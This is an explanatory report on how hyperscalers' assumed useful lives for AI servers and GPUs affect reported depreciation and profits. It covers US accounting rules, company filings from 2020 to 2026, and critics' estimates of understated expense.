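# Useful-life assumptions for AI servers and GPUs and their effect on reported profits

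## How depreciation turns server purchases into reported expense

A company that buys a server for artificial intelligence (AI) usually pays for it at once but records the cost as an expense, called depreciation, over several years. Management chooses the number of years. A longer period makes each year's expense smaller and each year's profit larger, although the company has spent the same money. Steve Cooper (2026) writes in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, that depreciation is becoming one of the largest expenses at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. These five are among the largest operators of data centres, often called hyperscalers, and they spend much of their money on GPUs, the chips most used to train and run AI models. Between 2020 and 2023 the largest cloud companies lengthened the lives they assume for their servers. In 2025 critics, most prominently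 the investor Michael Burry, said that the longer lives hid billions of dollars of expense.

The argument depends on a handful of accounting rules, which are easiest to follow with one imaginary server and small numbers.

### Spreading the cost

Suppose a company pays $120 for a server that brings in $50 of cash a year after power and staff costs. If the company counted the whole $120 as an expense in the first year, it would report a $70 loss that year and a $50 profit each year afterwards, even though the server did the same work every year. Accountants therefore record the purchase as an asset, and each year the company moves part of the cost into its expenses as depreciation. Spending on long-lasting assets, such as servers and buildings, is called capital expenditure.

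The share of the cost charged each year depends on the useful life, the period over which the company expects to use the asset. With a useful life of four years, depreciation on the $120 server is $30 a year, and reported profit is $20 a year. Charging the same amount every year is called straight-line depreciation. Front-loaded methods charge more in the early years. The cost not yet charged is the book value, which is $90 after one year, $60 after two and zero after four.

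Book value has little to do with what the server is worth. PwC's *Property, plant, equipment and other assets* (2021), an accounting firm's guide to the US rules, quotes the official description of depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". If a chip shortage pushed the resale price of the two-year-old server up to $100, its book value would stay at $60 and the next depreciation charge would still be $30. Depreciation starts when the server is installed and ready for its intended use, even if it then sits idle. A server that outlives its useful life can stay in the accounts at a value of zero, as PwC explains, and the company then keeps earning from it without recording any depreciation.

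### Whose estimate it is

Useful life is how long the owner expects to use a machine. It differs from physical life, which is how long the machine keeps working, and from economic life, in the sense of how long anyone in the market would find it worth running. PwC gives the example of a machine designed for ten years of use, which its owner always sells after five. Its useful life is five years, while its economic life may be ten. Obsolescence, competition and maintenance costs all affect the estimate of useful life. For AI chips, obsolescence is the hard one to judge. Shaffer (2026), in *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a business school teaching case, asks whether a chip that works for a decade can be economically obsolete in two years.

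Two companies can therefore own identical servers and report different useful lives without either breaking a rule. Cooper makes this point against the critics, and adds that residual value, the amount a company expects to recover when it disposes of an asset, narrows the gap in annual expense. Companies depreciate only the cost minus the residual value. An owner who plans to sell the $120 server for $40 after four years depreciates $80, or $20 a year. An owner who plans to scrap it after six years depreciates the full $120, also $20 a year. The gap narrows only if the company with the shorter life expects a decent sale price and includes it in the calculation.

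Cooper worries instead about depreciating a server as a single asset. International accounting rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but US rules do not. If $80 of the server's $120 cost is for chips that last four years and $40 is for casing, power supply and cabling that last eight, depreciating them separately gives an expense of $25 a year for the first four years. Depreciating the whole server over a blended life of six years gives $20 a year, a fifth less, even though no one has misstated how long any part lasts.

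### Extending the life

In the simple case, the server has a four-year life and no residual value. If the company decides after two years that the server will last six years in total, it spreads the remaining $60 of book value over the next four years, and the annual charge falls from $30 to $15. The table compares the two sets of accounts for the same server, which runs for six years in both.

| Year | Charge, four-year life | Book value at year end | Charge, life extended after year two | Book value at year end | Effect on profit |
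|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $90 | $30 | $90 | none |
| 2 | $30 | $60 | $30 | $60 | none |
| 3 | $30 | $30 | $15 | $45 | +$15 |
| 4 | $30 | $0 | $15 | $30 | +$15 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $15 | $15 | −$15 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $15 | $0 | −$15 |
| Total | $120 | | $120 | | $0 |

Profit in year three is $35 where it would have been $20, a rise of 75%. The $120 left the company's bank account in year one in both versions, and the expense over the server's whole life is $120 in both. (All of this leaves tax aside.)

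The new charge of $15 is also lower than the $20 a company would have charged if it had assumed six years from the start, because the first two years carried more of the cost than they would have under a six-year life. Cooper identifies this forward-only treatment as the second feature of the rules that should worry investors, since it makes the charge after a revision a poor guide to future spending.

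If the extension was a mistake and the company scraps the server at the end of year four, it must record the remaining $30 of book value as a loss. Compared with the original plan, profit is $15 higher in year three and $15 lower in year four. Cooper thinks this disciplines management, because an overlong life soon leads to higher depreciation or a disposal loss that somebody has to explain. He concedes that companies may leave disposal losses out of their adjusted profit figures.

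For a single server, a longer useful life only moves expense into later years. The effect is different for a company that buys a $120 server at the start of each year. If it depreciates each server over four years, it always has four under depreciation and charges $120 a year. If it then extends every life to six years, including those of the servers it already owns, the annual charge drops to $63 in the first year, rises to $83, $103, $113 and $118, and returns to $120 in the sixth. The lower charges add a total of $120 to reported profit, and this gain doesn't reverse as long as the company keeps buying one server a year.

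If purchases keep growing, the yearly charge never catches up with them. When purchases double every year, the charge is about 47% of the latest year's purchases with a four-year life and about 33% with a six-year life. If the six-year assumption is wrong and every server is scrapped after four years, with the remaining $40 taken as a loss, the yearly total is still only about 35%. It stays low because the losses come from the small purchases of several years ago, while the longer life reduces the charge on today's large purchases. So the correction that Cooper describes can stay hidden until growth slows.

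### Why the past stays as reported

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for US companies. FASB's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005) treats a new useful life as a change in estimate, which affects only the current and later years. The company may not restate earlier profits, so years one and two in the example keep their $30 charges.

The company must disclose how the change affected its profit and earnings per share in the current period. PwC reproduces the current FASB text, which gives a change in the service lives of depreciable assets as an example. The notes to the year-three accounts will therefore give the effect of the $15, but FASB does not require a forecast of the $15 reductions in years five and six. A company that changes its depreciation method, say from straight-line to front-loaded, must give its reasons and show why the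 new method is preferable. FASB does not require that explanation for a longer life, as long as the facts justify the new estimate.

A company must correct an error by restating its past accounts, which it doesn't do for a change in estimate. FASB defines an error as a mistake in arithmetic, a misapplied rule, or an oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared its accounts. *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, distinguishes an error from a change in estimate by whether the information behind the change is new. Suppose the company's own records in year one already showed that its servers last six years, but its accountants overlooked them. The first two charges of $30 would then be errors. If the error is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, the company must reissue its accounts with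 charges of $20. A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, has four business days to warn investors that they can no longer rely on the old accounts.

The same two-year extension can thus be routine or an embarrassment, depending on what the company knew and when. Outsiders can rarely see that.

A commentary in the National Law Review uses this rule to defend the hyperscalers, saying that a longer life for GPUs is a change in estimate, not an error correction or "fraud", though the company must be able to support it to an auditor. That classification is correct, but it does not protect an estimate that management does not believe. In *Litigation Release No. 19351* (2005), the SEC accused former officers of Waste Management, a refuse company, of overstating profits by $1.7 billion between 1992 and 1997, partly by repeatedly extending the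 lives of trucks and containers and inflating their salvage values. The company's 1998 restatement was the largest in history at the time. Four of the officers settled for $30.8 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Depreciation was only part of the case, which also involved unrecorded write-offs and expenses wrongly treated as assets.

### The write-down test

US rules include a test for overstated book values. FASB's *Accounting for the Impairment or Disposal of Long-Lived Assets* (2001) set out the test, and Deloitte's *Overview of the Accounting and Reporting for Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* describes the current version, which works the same way. The company first adds up the cash it expects from using the equipment and eventually disposing of it. If the total is at least as large as the book value, the company records no loss. If the total is smaller,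 the company records a loss equal to any excess of book value over fair value, which is roughly the price in an ordinary sale. It cannot reverse that loss while it keeps the equipment in use.

The sum in the first step is undiscounted, so a dollar expected in three years counts as much as a dollar today. Suppose the server, with its extended life, has a book value of $45 at the end of year three. Newer chips have arrived, and the company now expects only $16 a year from it for the remaining three years. The total of $48 exceeds the book value, so the server passes. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay about $40 for the same cash. FASB defines an asset as impaired when its book value exceeds its fair value, so this server is impaired, but the company records no loss. The server fails the test only if the forecast drops below $15 a year. International rules are stricter here because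 they discount the expected cash (Shivaram Rajgopal, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, 2026).

A server is even less likely to fail the test when its assumed life is only somewhat too long. If it still earns $50 a year but will be worthless after year four, the one remaining year of cash covers its $45 book value, so it passes even on an accurate forecast. FASB tells companies to use their own assumptions and count cash over the remaining useful life, so a company that believes the server will last six years will count three more years, or $150. The doubtful estimate thus raises both the book value and the forecast cash that justifies it. FASB does require the assumptions to be reasonable in relation to the company's budgets and other internal projections, which limits how far the forecast can depart from them.

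Grouping assets weakens the test further. A company tests equipment at the lowest level where cash flows are largely independent of those from other assets, and for a server that level may be quite high. Deloitte's *Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified as Held and Used* gives the example of a fleet of interchangeable trucks, planes or cargo ships, which a company may test as one unit if it cannot identify the cash from each vehicle. A hall of interchangeable servers closely resembles that fleet. A server with $45 of book value and $30 of expected cash would fail alone, but if it is grouped with a newer one that has $100 of book value and $250 of expected cash, the group passes easily, with $280 of expected cash against $145 of book value. Some shared assets, such as a central research facility, have no separate cash flows, so the company tests them against the cash flows of the whole business.

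All this happens only after a warning sign, which PwC calls an impairment indicator. FASB's examples include a sharp fall in the equipment's market price, a big change in how the company uses it, and an expectation that the company will more likely than not dispose of it well before its useful life ends. The last example applies when the assumed useful life is too long, but only if management expects the early disposal.

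When an asset's useful life proves wrong, the better remedy is to change it, and US rules leave the timing largely to the company. PwC notes that the rules don't explicitly require a review of equipment lives every period, but it advises one whenever events call for it, even if the equipment has just passed the first step of the write-down test. Shortening a life can raise depreciation expense abruptly. In PwC's worked example, equipment that cost $32,000 is depreciated by $3,000 a year over a ten-year life. After four years, the owner decides to use it for only one more year and then sell it for $5,000, which raises the final year's charge to $15,000.

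## What company filings show about server lives and profits, 2020 to 2026

Around 2019 the big cloud companies mostly assumed that a server lasted three years. By the middle of 2024 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle were all assuming six. That change cuts the yearly charge on the imaginary $120 server from $40 to $20. The companies lengthened their estimates in steps, and their accounts give a dollar figure for nearly every step because US rules require a company to disclose how a change in estimate affects its profit.

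The table gives the effects companies reported afterwards for the first financial year under the new useful life, except for Oracle, whose figure covers a single quarter. Microsoft and Oracle reported the effect on operating income, which rises by the same amount as depreciation falls.

| Company | Starting | Change in assumed life | Effect on depreciation or operating income | Effect on net income | Reason stated |
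|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers, 3 to 4 years | Depreciation −$2.7bn | +$2.0bn | Better hardware, software and data centre design |
| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers, 3 to 4 years; network equipment, 2 to 4 | Operating income +$2.7bn | +$2.3bn | Useful-life assessment |
| Alphabet | January 2021 | Servers, 3 to 4 years; some network equipment, 3 to 5 | Depreciation −$2.6bn | +$2.0bn | Useful-life assessment |
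| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers, 4 to 5 years; network equipment, 5 to 6 | Depreciation −$3.6bn | +$2.8bn | Better hardware, software and data centre design |
| Meta | Spring and late 2022 | Servers, 4 to 4.5 to 5 years | Depreciation −$0.86bn | +$0.69bn | Useful-life review |
| Oracle | June 2022 | Servers, 4 to 5 years | Operating income +$0.13bn in one quarter | Not disclosed | Useful-life assessment |
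| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment, 4 to 6 years | Operating income +$3.7bn | +$3.0bn | Software that made the equipment more efficient to run |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers, 4 to 6 years; some network equipment, 5 to 6 | Depreciation −$3.9bn | +$3.0bn | Useful-life assessment |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers, 5 to 6 years | Depreciation −$3.2bn | +$2.5bn | Useful-life study |
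| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment, 6 to 5 years | Depreciation +$1.4bn | −$1.0bn | Faster technical change, especially in AI |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets, to 5.5 years | Depreciation −$2.92bn | +$2.59bn | Useful-life assessment |

Oracle also extended its assumed server life from five years to six in mid-2024. The only reduction in the table is Amazon's in 2025, which covered part of its fleet.

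### Reading the disclosed effects

Each figure covers one year. A company can stop reporting the figure after the first year, even if the longer life continues to reduce depreciation, as Amazon's six-year life did in 2025 and 2026. Castillo's *Accounting policy changes boost tech earnings*, an analysis for the financial research firm Hudson Labs, called the 2022 gains "one-time only" unless the companies kept changing their estimates. That is true of profit growth, because a longer life improves the comparison with the previous year only once, but profit itself stays higher for years.

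The companies also count different equipment when they report the effect of a change in useful life. Castillo found that Amazon and Alphabet include servers they bought during the year, while Microsoft and Oracle include only those they already owned. Meta also uses the narrower count. This difference largely explains which forecasts came true, because the effect on servers a company already owns can be calculated in advance. Microsoft expected its 2022 change to add about $3.7 billion to operating income, and it did. Meta told investors early in 2025 to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation that year, and later reported a reduction of $2.92 billion.

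Amazon's forecast for 2025 was much further from the reported figure. Amazon expected the shorter life to cut operating income by about $700 million, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), a Bloomberg story, but the reported rise in depreciation was $1.4 billion. The reported figure includes the large amount of equipment that arrived during the year. According to Amazon's property note, which edgar.tools (2026) reproduces, the original cost of its servers and networking equipment was $113.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $172.5 billion a year later.

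Amazon's 2025 cut raised depreciation by more each quarter. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which quotes the filings, puts the increase at $217 million in the first quarter, $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third, which leaves roughly $500 million for the fourth. The 2024 extension lowered depreciation by $897 million in its first quarter, $786 million in its second and $760 million in its third. An extension lowers depreciation most on old servers. A server with one year left under the old assumption gets two, so its annual charge halves, while the charge on a new server falls by only a sixth. After that first year, the old server would have had no depreciation left under the old assumption, but now it has another year of it.

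Secondary accounts of these changes are unreliable. Castillo reported that the 2022 change improved Amazon's operating loss by $2.2 billion in what was then the latest quarter. The filings that Hudson Labs quotes show that the change reduced depreciation by $882 million in that quarter, and that the $2.2 billion is the gain in net income over nine months. Castillo also says Alphabet led the wave of extensions, although the same article dates Amazon's and Microsoft's first extensions to 2020 and Alphabet's to 2021. Bloomberg's summary puts Oracle's first extension in 2023, which is the financial year; it took effect at the end of May 2022. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that Meta's 2025 extension would "save it approximately $2.9 billion", although the extension saves no cash.

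The effect of longer server lives depended on how much profit a company was already making. Amazon made a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022, and without the longer lives the loss would have been about twice as large. By Castillo's calculation, Microsoft's two-year extension raised one quarter's earnings from $2.23 to $2.35 a share, and the lower figure would have missed expectations. Oracle's gain for a quarter was 5 cents a share on earnings of 53 cents.

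According to Hudson Labs, the operating margin of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rose from 24.0% in the first quarter of 2023 to 37.6% a year later. Lower depreciation explains only about 3.6 of those 13.6 percentage points, even if all $897 million of the reduction in the first quarter of 2024 belonged to AWS. The recovery in AWS profits was therefore mostly not an accounting effect. Depreciation has grown from 11% of AWS sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, so an error of one year in the assumed life would distort profit far more now than when Amazon first chose six years.

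### Why the companies expected servers to last longer

Most of the reasons companies give for changing server lives are short, and several are little more than a statement that a review took place. In a useful-life study, a company compares the useful life in its accounts with how long its machines have stayed in service and how long it plans to keep the current ones. This is a sensible basis for an estimate, but companies publish the result without the data, so outsiders can't tell how well the evidence supports it.

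In 2022, Amazon attributed its longer server lives to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed her company's that year to software that made it more efficient at operating its equipment. Software can plausibly extend a server's life by moving work off a machine that is starting to fail, so that one bad part no longer forces its retirement, and by giving older, slower servers jobs that don't need speed.

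Castillo suspected that the main cause was slower progress in hardware, which reduced the pressure to upgrade. None of the companies named this cause. Suppose, for illustration, that an old server uses $30 of electricity a year, and a new one costs $120 and uses $15. If the new server does the same work as the old one, replacing it saves $15 a year and takes eight years to pay off. If the new server does the work of four old ones, it saves $105 a year and pays for itself in a little over a year. So when hardware improves slowly, a company can run its servers until they fail instead of scrapping machines that still work.

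Better software and cooling make machines last longer, which supports a longer assumed life in any data centre, including those with AI chips. Slow chip progress supports a longer life only while progress stays slow, and Amazon cited fast progress when it shortened some of its useful-life estimates in 2025.

Seven of the eleven changes in the table had already begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Those changes mostly covered ordinary servers, which store files, run websites and answer database queries. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years* reported that Meta's 2022 extensions covered only its non-AI servers. The early changes were therefore probably not meant to hide the cost of an AI boom that hadn't started. They may still have been convenient. The second round came in 2022, a poor year for technology profits, and Castillo, who thought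 the new lives were probably justified, remarked that results would otherwise have been even more disappointing.

Critics have a stronger case about what happened next. As Sean (2026) points out in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, a primer for investors, none of the filings has a separate line for GPUs. AI chips are counted under servers and network equipment. A company that settled on six years after studying ordinary servers could buy tens of billions of dollars of AI machines and put them into the same category. It would not have to announce anything, because the estimated life for the category would be the same even though its contents had changed.

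### Opposite directions in January 2025

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful lives of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened those of most of its servers. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year attribute the cut to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. Meta said it had completed an assessment. The Star reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, presented the longer lives to investors as one of the company's efficiency gains.

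Cooper doesn't accept some commentators' view that this divergence proves managers can set the numbers to suit their earnings. The companies also diverged less than the headlines suggest. Amazon shortened its lives from six years to a range of five to six, while Meta lengthened its lives from a range of four to five years to a range of five to 5.5. Judged only by the lives in force in 2025, Meta would seem the more cautious of the two.

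Amazon did not say how large the "subset" of its fleet that it moved from six years to five was, but the dollar effect gives a rough limit. The cut raises a new server's yearly charge from a sixth of its cost to a fifth, an increase of a thirtieth of its cost. The increase is larger for most older servers, because the company spreads their remaining book value over fewer years. An extra $1.4 billion therefore points to no more than about $42 billion of equipment, or somewhat more if the subset included many machines close to zero book value. That is about 29% of the average cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment over the year, which was around $143 billion. The true share is a bit higher because that total includes machines already at zero book value, but most of the fleet probably stayed at six years. Hudson Labs' list of recent changes shows Amazon's servers going from six years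 to five without the word "subset", which makes the cut look several times bigger than it was.

Meta's number is odd in the other direction, because it is too big for a half-year extension. Its servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion by the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Spread over five years, that gives at most $13.7 billion of depreciation a year, and the $2.92 billion reduction is 21% of that. Moving from five years to 5.5 lowers the annual charge on a new server by only 9%, and the cut reaches 20% only when a server has two years left. The typical Meta server would therefore have had to be well past the middle of its life, which doesn't fit with the company's quarterly capital expenditure more than doubling between early 2023 and the autumn of 2024.

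The likelier explanation is that some of the equipment started from a shorter life. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* quotes the range in Meta's accounts for 2023 and 2024 as four to five years. Sean's table puts the range in the latest annual report at five to 5.5 years, so the bottom rose by a year. If the 2022 extensions left out AI servers, as Data Center Frontier reported, those servers may well have still been at four years. In that case, Meta gave its AI hardware the longest extension in the fleet on the same day that Amazon cited AI as a reason to shorten useful lives. This is an inference because Meta published only the range, and network gear could account for part of the gap.

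The reported figures also understate the difference between the two companies, because Amazon's $1.4 billion includes equipment bought in 2025 and Meta's $2.92 billion doesn't. The cost of Meta's servers and network assets grew by at least $29.6 billion that year. If those assets would otherwise have had five-year lives, and were in use for half the year on average, the longer life reduced depreciation by roughly another $0.3 billion. The reduction would be larger for any that would have had four-year lives. Tax widens the difference in net income a little further, because about 89 cents of each dollar of Meta's lower depreciation reached net income, compared with about 76 cents in the dollar for Amazon over the first nine months of 2025.

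The filings aren't enough to tell whether Amazon or Meta got its estimate wrong. Amazon rents much of its hardware to customers, who can ask for the newest chip and leave if they don't get it. Meta uses its machines mainly for its own services, so it can move older chips to easier jobs without asking anyone. That is a reasonable basis for Meta to expect a longer life than Amazon does, though Meta didn't give this reason. It also doesn't explain why Meta raised its estimate in a year when Amazon saw technical change speeding up. Cooper is right that a difference between companies is not evidence of an error, but that is a weaker defence of a revision, because a revision is a claim that something has changed.

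### The equipment that Amazon retired early

In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon decided to retire some servers and network equipment before the end of their assumed useful lives, and it recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges. It expected these retirements to reduce operating income by roughly another $600 million in 2025.

The charge follows from the rules for a change in estimate. Three years into a six-year life, the $120 server has a book value of $60, and its depreciation is $5 a quarter. If the owner now decides to switch it off in three months, its remaining life falls to one quarter, and the whole $60 becomes an expense in that quarter instead of being spread over the next three years.

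The $920 million is mostly the remaining book value of machines that Amazon retired early, so it gives a rough idea of how much hardware was involved. If the machines were halfway through their lives on average, they had originally cost about $1.8 billion, under 2% of the servers and network equipment that Amazon owned. If they had only a sixth of their lives left, they had cost about $5.5 billion, or 5%. Amazon didn't say whether the machines were GPUs or ordinary servers.

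Cooper uses the episode as an example of the accounts correcting themselves. He adds that it doesn't prove Amazon's earlier estimate was wrong, which is strictly true. A company can retire a working server to free space and electricity for a better one, and may not have been able to foresee that. But Amazon had extended its servers' useful life to six years only in January 2024. The change cut its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion, and before the year ended Amazon took a charge equal to more than a quarter of that amount. Neither the reduction nor the charge can be seen from the yearly depreciation total alone.

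The episode also shows that this kind of correction is uneven. The extension lowered depreciation on all of Amazon's servers still on the books, while the retirement charge covered only the machines Amazon had decided to switch off. A server that would no longer be worth buying new, but that Amazon has no plan to retire, stays on its six-year schedule.

### The lives in use in 2026

In October 2026, Sean summarized the server lives in the companies' latest annual reports. Amazon still used six years for most servers and five for the rest, Meta used five to 5.5, and Alphabet generally used six. Microsoft gave a range of two to six years, which is so wide that it is nearly useless. Annual depreciation on $1 billion of equipment would be $500 million over two years but $167 million over six. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft had announced a new change to its server lives, and Microsoft's 2026 change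 applied to its buildings. Michael Burry disputes the industry's server lives and says that it will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a useful life of five to six years for the company's chips, servers and networking gear in his latest letter to shareholders. Amazon's accounts use the same range but don't mention chips, so the letter confirms that the estimate covers them.

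In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal memos, reported that Meta would keep certain non-AI servers for seven years instead of six because memory chips were scarce. Newsquawk relayed the report in *Meta (META) will run some servers longer in response to memory shortage*. The six-year figure doesn't match Meta's accounts, where the longest life for a server was 5.5 years. The memos appear to describe how long Meta runs the servers rather than how long it depreciates them. If so, a server that runs for seven years reaches a book value of zero after 5.5 years and adds no depreciation expense in its last eighteen months.

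So Meta's accounting life for ordinary servers looks cautious. The report has no comparable finding for GPUs. If anything, the two compete for the same parts, since a company short of memory chips will put them in its new AI machines first and keep its old web servers running longer.

Smaller companies have mostly lengthened the lives of their servers, as the giants did earlier. Hudson Labs lists seven firms that recently disclosed changes to the lives of servers or similar equipment. Six lengthened them, and the seventh, Amazon, shortened them. Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies, went from five years to six, which raised its reported pre-tax income by about $180 million for the year to March 2025. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, and Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of websites, also went from five years to six, with effects of a few million dollars.

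The specialist GPU renters are a cleaner test than any of these, because AI servers are most of what they own. CoreWeave, the best known of them, raised the useful life of its technology equipment from five years to six in January 2023. According to Sean, the change lowered its total expenses for 2023 by $20 million, which is small next to the billions in the table above. But CoreWeave was tiny then, and it has applied the six-year life to every server it has bought since without further disclosure. Nebius, a competitor based in Amsterdam, was using four years in 2025. On $1 billion of GPU servers, CoreWeave would record $167 million a year in depreciation and Nebius $250 million, or 50% more, though both buy the hardware from the same supplier and rent it to similar customers.

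## The 2025 estimates that AI chip depreciation was understated

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who made his name by betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, wrote on X that the hyperscalers were understating depreciation by assuming overly long useful lives for their chips and servers. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He put the true life at two to three years, shorter than even the four years that Nebius assumes. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reported his estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year. Burry said that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profit by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

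Burry published a chart with the claim. According to Altimetry, an investment research firm that doubts his case, it showed how the five companies had changed the useful lives of their servers and network equipment. The companies' filings confirm those changes. To get from them to $176 billion, Burry also needed a forecast of each company's purchases, an estimate of how much would go to AI hardware, and an assumption about resale. In *The Useful Life Question*, Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, takes the depreciation problem seriously but declines to endorse the dollar figures. He warns others not to endorse them without a model that links each company's future purchases to its depreciation schedule.

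In February 2026 Burry issued larger estimates, now assuming that AI chips last 2.5 years. *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting* (Mishra, 2026) reports an average profit overstatement of 24% across the hyperscalers and 48% to 62% at Oracle, depending on the server life. Mishra adds that a 2.5-year life would wipe out the companies' reported profitability, but the percentages don't support this, since even at 62% Oracle would keep about $62 of every $100 of profit it reports.

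The February figures also included a $226 billion overstatement of assets by the end of 2028. A company that charges too little depreciation carries its equipment at too high a book value by the same amount, so this figure should equal all the missing depreciation up to that date. If Burry used the same assumptions both times, about $50 billion of it would date from before 2026. (He may not have. A life of 2.5 years is at the middle of his earlier range, and purchase forecasts had probably moved too.)

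### Other critics in 2025

Others had raised the complaint before Burry. Roytburg recounts that The Economist estimated in September 2025 that a three-year life would cut the same five companies' annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year life would double the reduction. Burry's yearly figure is more than twice The Economist's, probably because it covers later years, when the companies will own far more hardware. In October, a post on DSHR's Blog (2025) described the longer lives as "accounting games".

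Jim Morrow, who founded the investment firm Callodine Capital, told Roytburg that Burry was "spot on". His rule of thumb was that $35 billion of GPUs loses $1 billion to depreciation each month it sits without power. That rate implies a life of 35 months, close to Burry's estimate. It is a fair way to describe lost value, but the loss would mostly not appear in the accounts, because machines still waiting for electricity generally aren't ready for use and so haven't started depreciating. The National Law Review commentary puts the hyperscalers' assets under construction at more than $100 billion, none of which is included in current depreciation, whichever useful life the companies choose.

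Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, goes further than Burry. He estimates that a chip's economic life, the time before newer chips take away most of its value, is one to two years. Critics point out that Nvidia's three-year-old H100 chips are still in heavy use. Jarc answers that a few AI companies are using investors' money to sell computing below cost, which props up demand for old chips.

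In November 2025, Stocktwits reported a calculation of CoreWeave's profits by Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). CoreWeave's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were running at $3.4 billion a year, and its interest at $1.2 billion. Chanos valued the company's GPUs at $20 billion and assumed they would last ten years, which he called "generous". Depreciation would then be $2 billion a year, leaving $0.2 billion. With the six-year life that CoreWeave itself uses, depreciation would be $3.3 billion a year and the company would lose about $1.1 billion.

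Chanos's complaint differs from Burry's, although people often lump the two together. Chanos was attacking a profit measure that ignores depreciation altogether, so his criticism holds even if CoreWeave's six-year schedule is right. In October he had done a similar calculation using seven years, the top of a range that CoreWeave's chief executive had mentioned, and found that the company earned no return on its $19.1 billion of capital. He came closer to Burry's position only in December. Tiger Brokers' *Nvidia's Depreciation Time Bomb* reports that he accused Oracle and CoreWeave of overstating their future profitability with six-year schedules, based on falling rents for older Nvidia chips.

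### How growth turns a wrong life into profit

Suppose a company uses a six-year life when the right one is three years. While its purchases stay steady, the mistake has no lasting effect on annual depreciation. At $60 of purchases a year, annual depreciation settles at $60 under either life.

If purchases have grown by 50% a year to reach $60, the last six years of purchases are $60, $40, $26.67, $17.78, $11.85 and $7.90. Annual depreciation is $42 with a three-year life (a third of the latest three years' purchases) and $27 with a six-year life (a sixth of all six). The older purchases are too small to make up for the lower charge on the recent ones. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, always with $60 of purchases in the latest year.

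| Yearly growth in purchases | Charge, three-year life | Charge, six-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60.0 | $60.0 | $0 |
| 25% | $48.8 | $36.9 | $11.9 |
| 50% | $42.2 | $27.4 | $14.9 |
| 100% | $35.0 | $19.7 | $15.3 |

Beyond about 50% growth, the difference stays near a quarter of the latest year's purchases. For depreciation to be understated by $59 billion a year, as Burry's total implies, the five companies would have to buy roughly $235 billion of servers and network equipment a year, on average, from 2026 to 2028. That is plausible, since the original cost of such equipment, net of retirements, rose by about $59 billion at Amazon and at least $30 billion at Meta in 2025 alone. Burry's total therefore depends mostly on whether a three-year useful life is right.

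Cooper replies that if the lives are too long, "the short-term earnings benefit will soon be reversed", but a simple example suggests that the reversal could take years. If purchases grow by 50% a year to $60 and then stay there, the gap between the three-year charge and the lower six-year charge widens to $17 in the first flat year, because the three-year charge adjusts faster. The gap is $16 in the second year, $9 in the third and $3 in the fourth, and it disappears in the fifth. The earlier gains start to reverse only when purchases fall. If purchases then halve to $30 a year, the six-year charge is higher than the three-year charge by $5 in the first year, $10 in the second and $15 in the third. The extra expense would therefore arrive in a slump, when it would be especially hard for the company to explain.

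Scrapping each server after three years speeds this up. With 50% growth, though, depreciation and write-offs total $34 against a correct figure of $42, so the write-offs close only about half of the gap. Burry's argument doesn't depend on companies scrapping old chips. If the chips keep running but earn very little, companies aren't forced to write them off, and the whole gap remains.

All these calculations assume that a three-year-old server is worth nothing. Cooper's point about residual value implies that if the owner can sell the server for half its cost after three years, the annual charge is the same as under a six-year life. So to show that a six-year life understates the expense, a critic has to show that the server loses more than half its value in three years, as Burry and Chanos both believe it does.

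### How long a chip stays worth using

Burry gave his reasons in his Substack newsletter, and MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground* summarizes and disputes them. Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months and now releases one every year. Each generation also does more work with the same electricity, so an old chip eventually becomes too expensive to keep running. Burry argues that the long service of older servers is no guide to how long current chips will stay useful, because progress was slower then.

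A chip can still earn money after a newer one is released, so the release schedule alone is weak evidence of its useful life. Whether the owner should keep it depends on what could replace it. Suppose an old server earns $30 a year after running costs, while a new one earns $80 a year, costs $120 and lasts four years. If the building has room and electricity for both, the owner should keep the old server. If not, the owner should replace it even though it still works, because the new one would earn $50 a year after its purchase cost. Burry's argument is therefore strongest where power is short. Morrow described such shortages to Roytburg, with finished data centres in Santa Clara and Northern Virginia waiting for grid connections.

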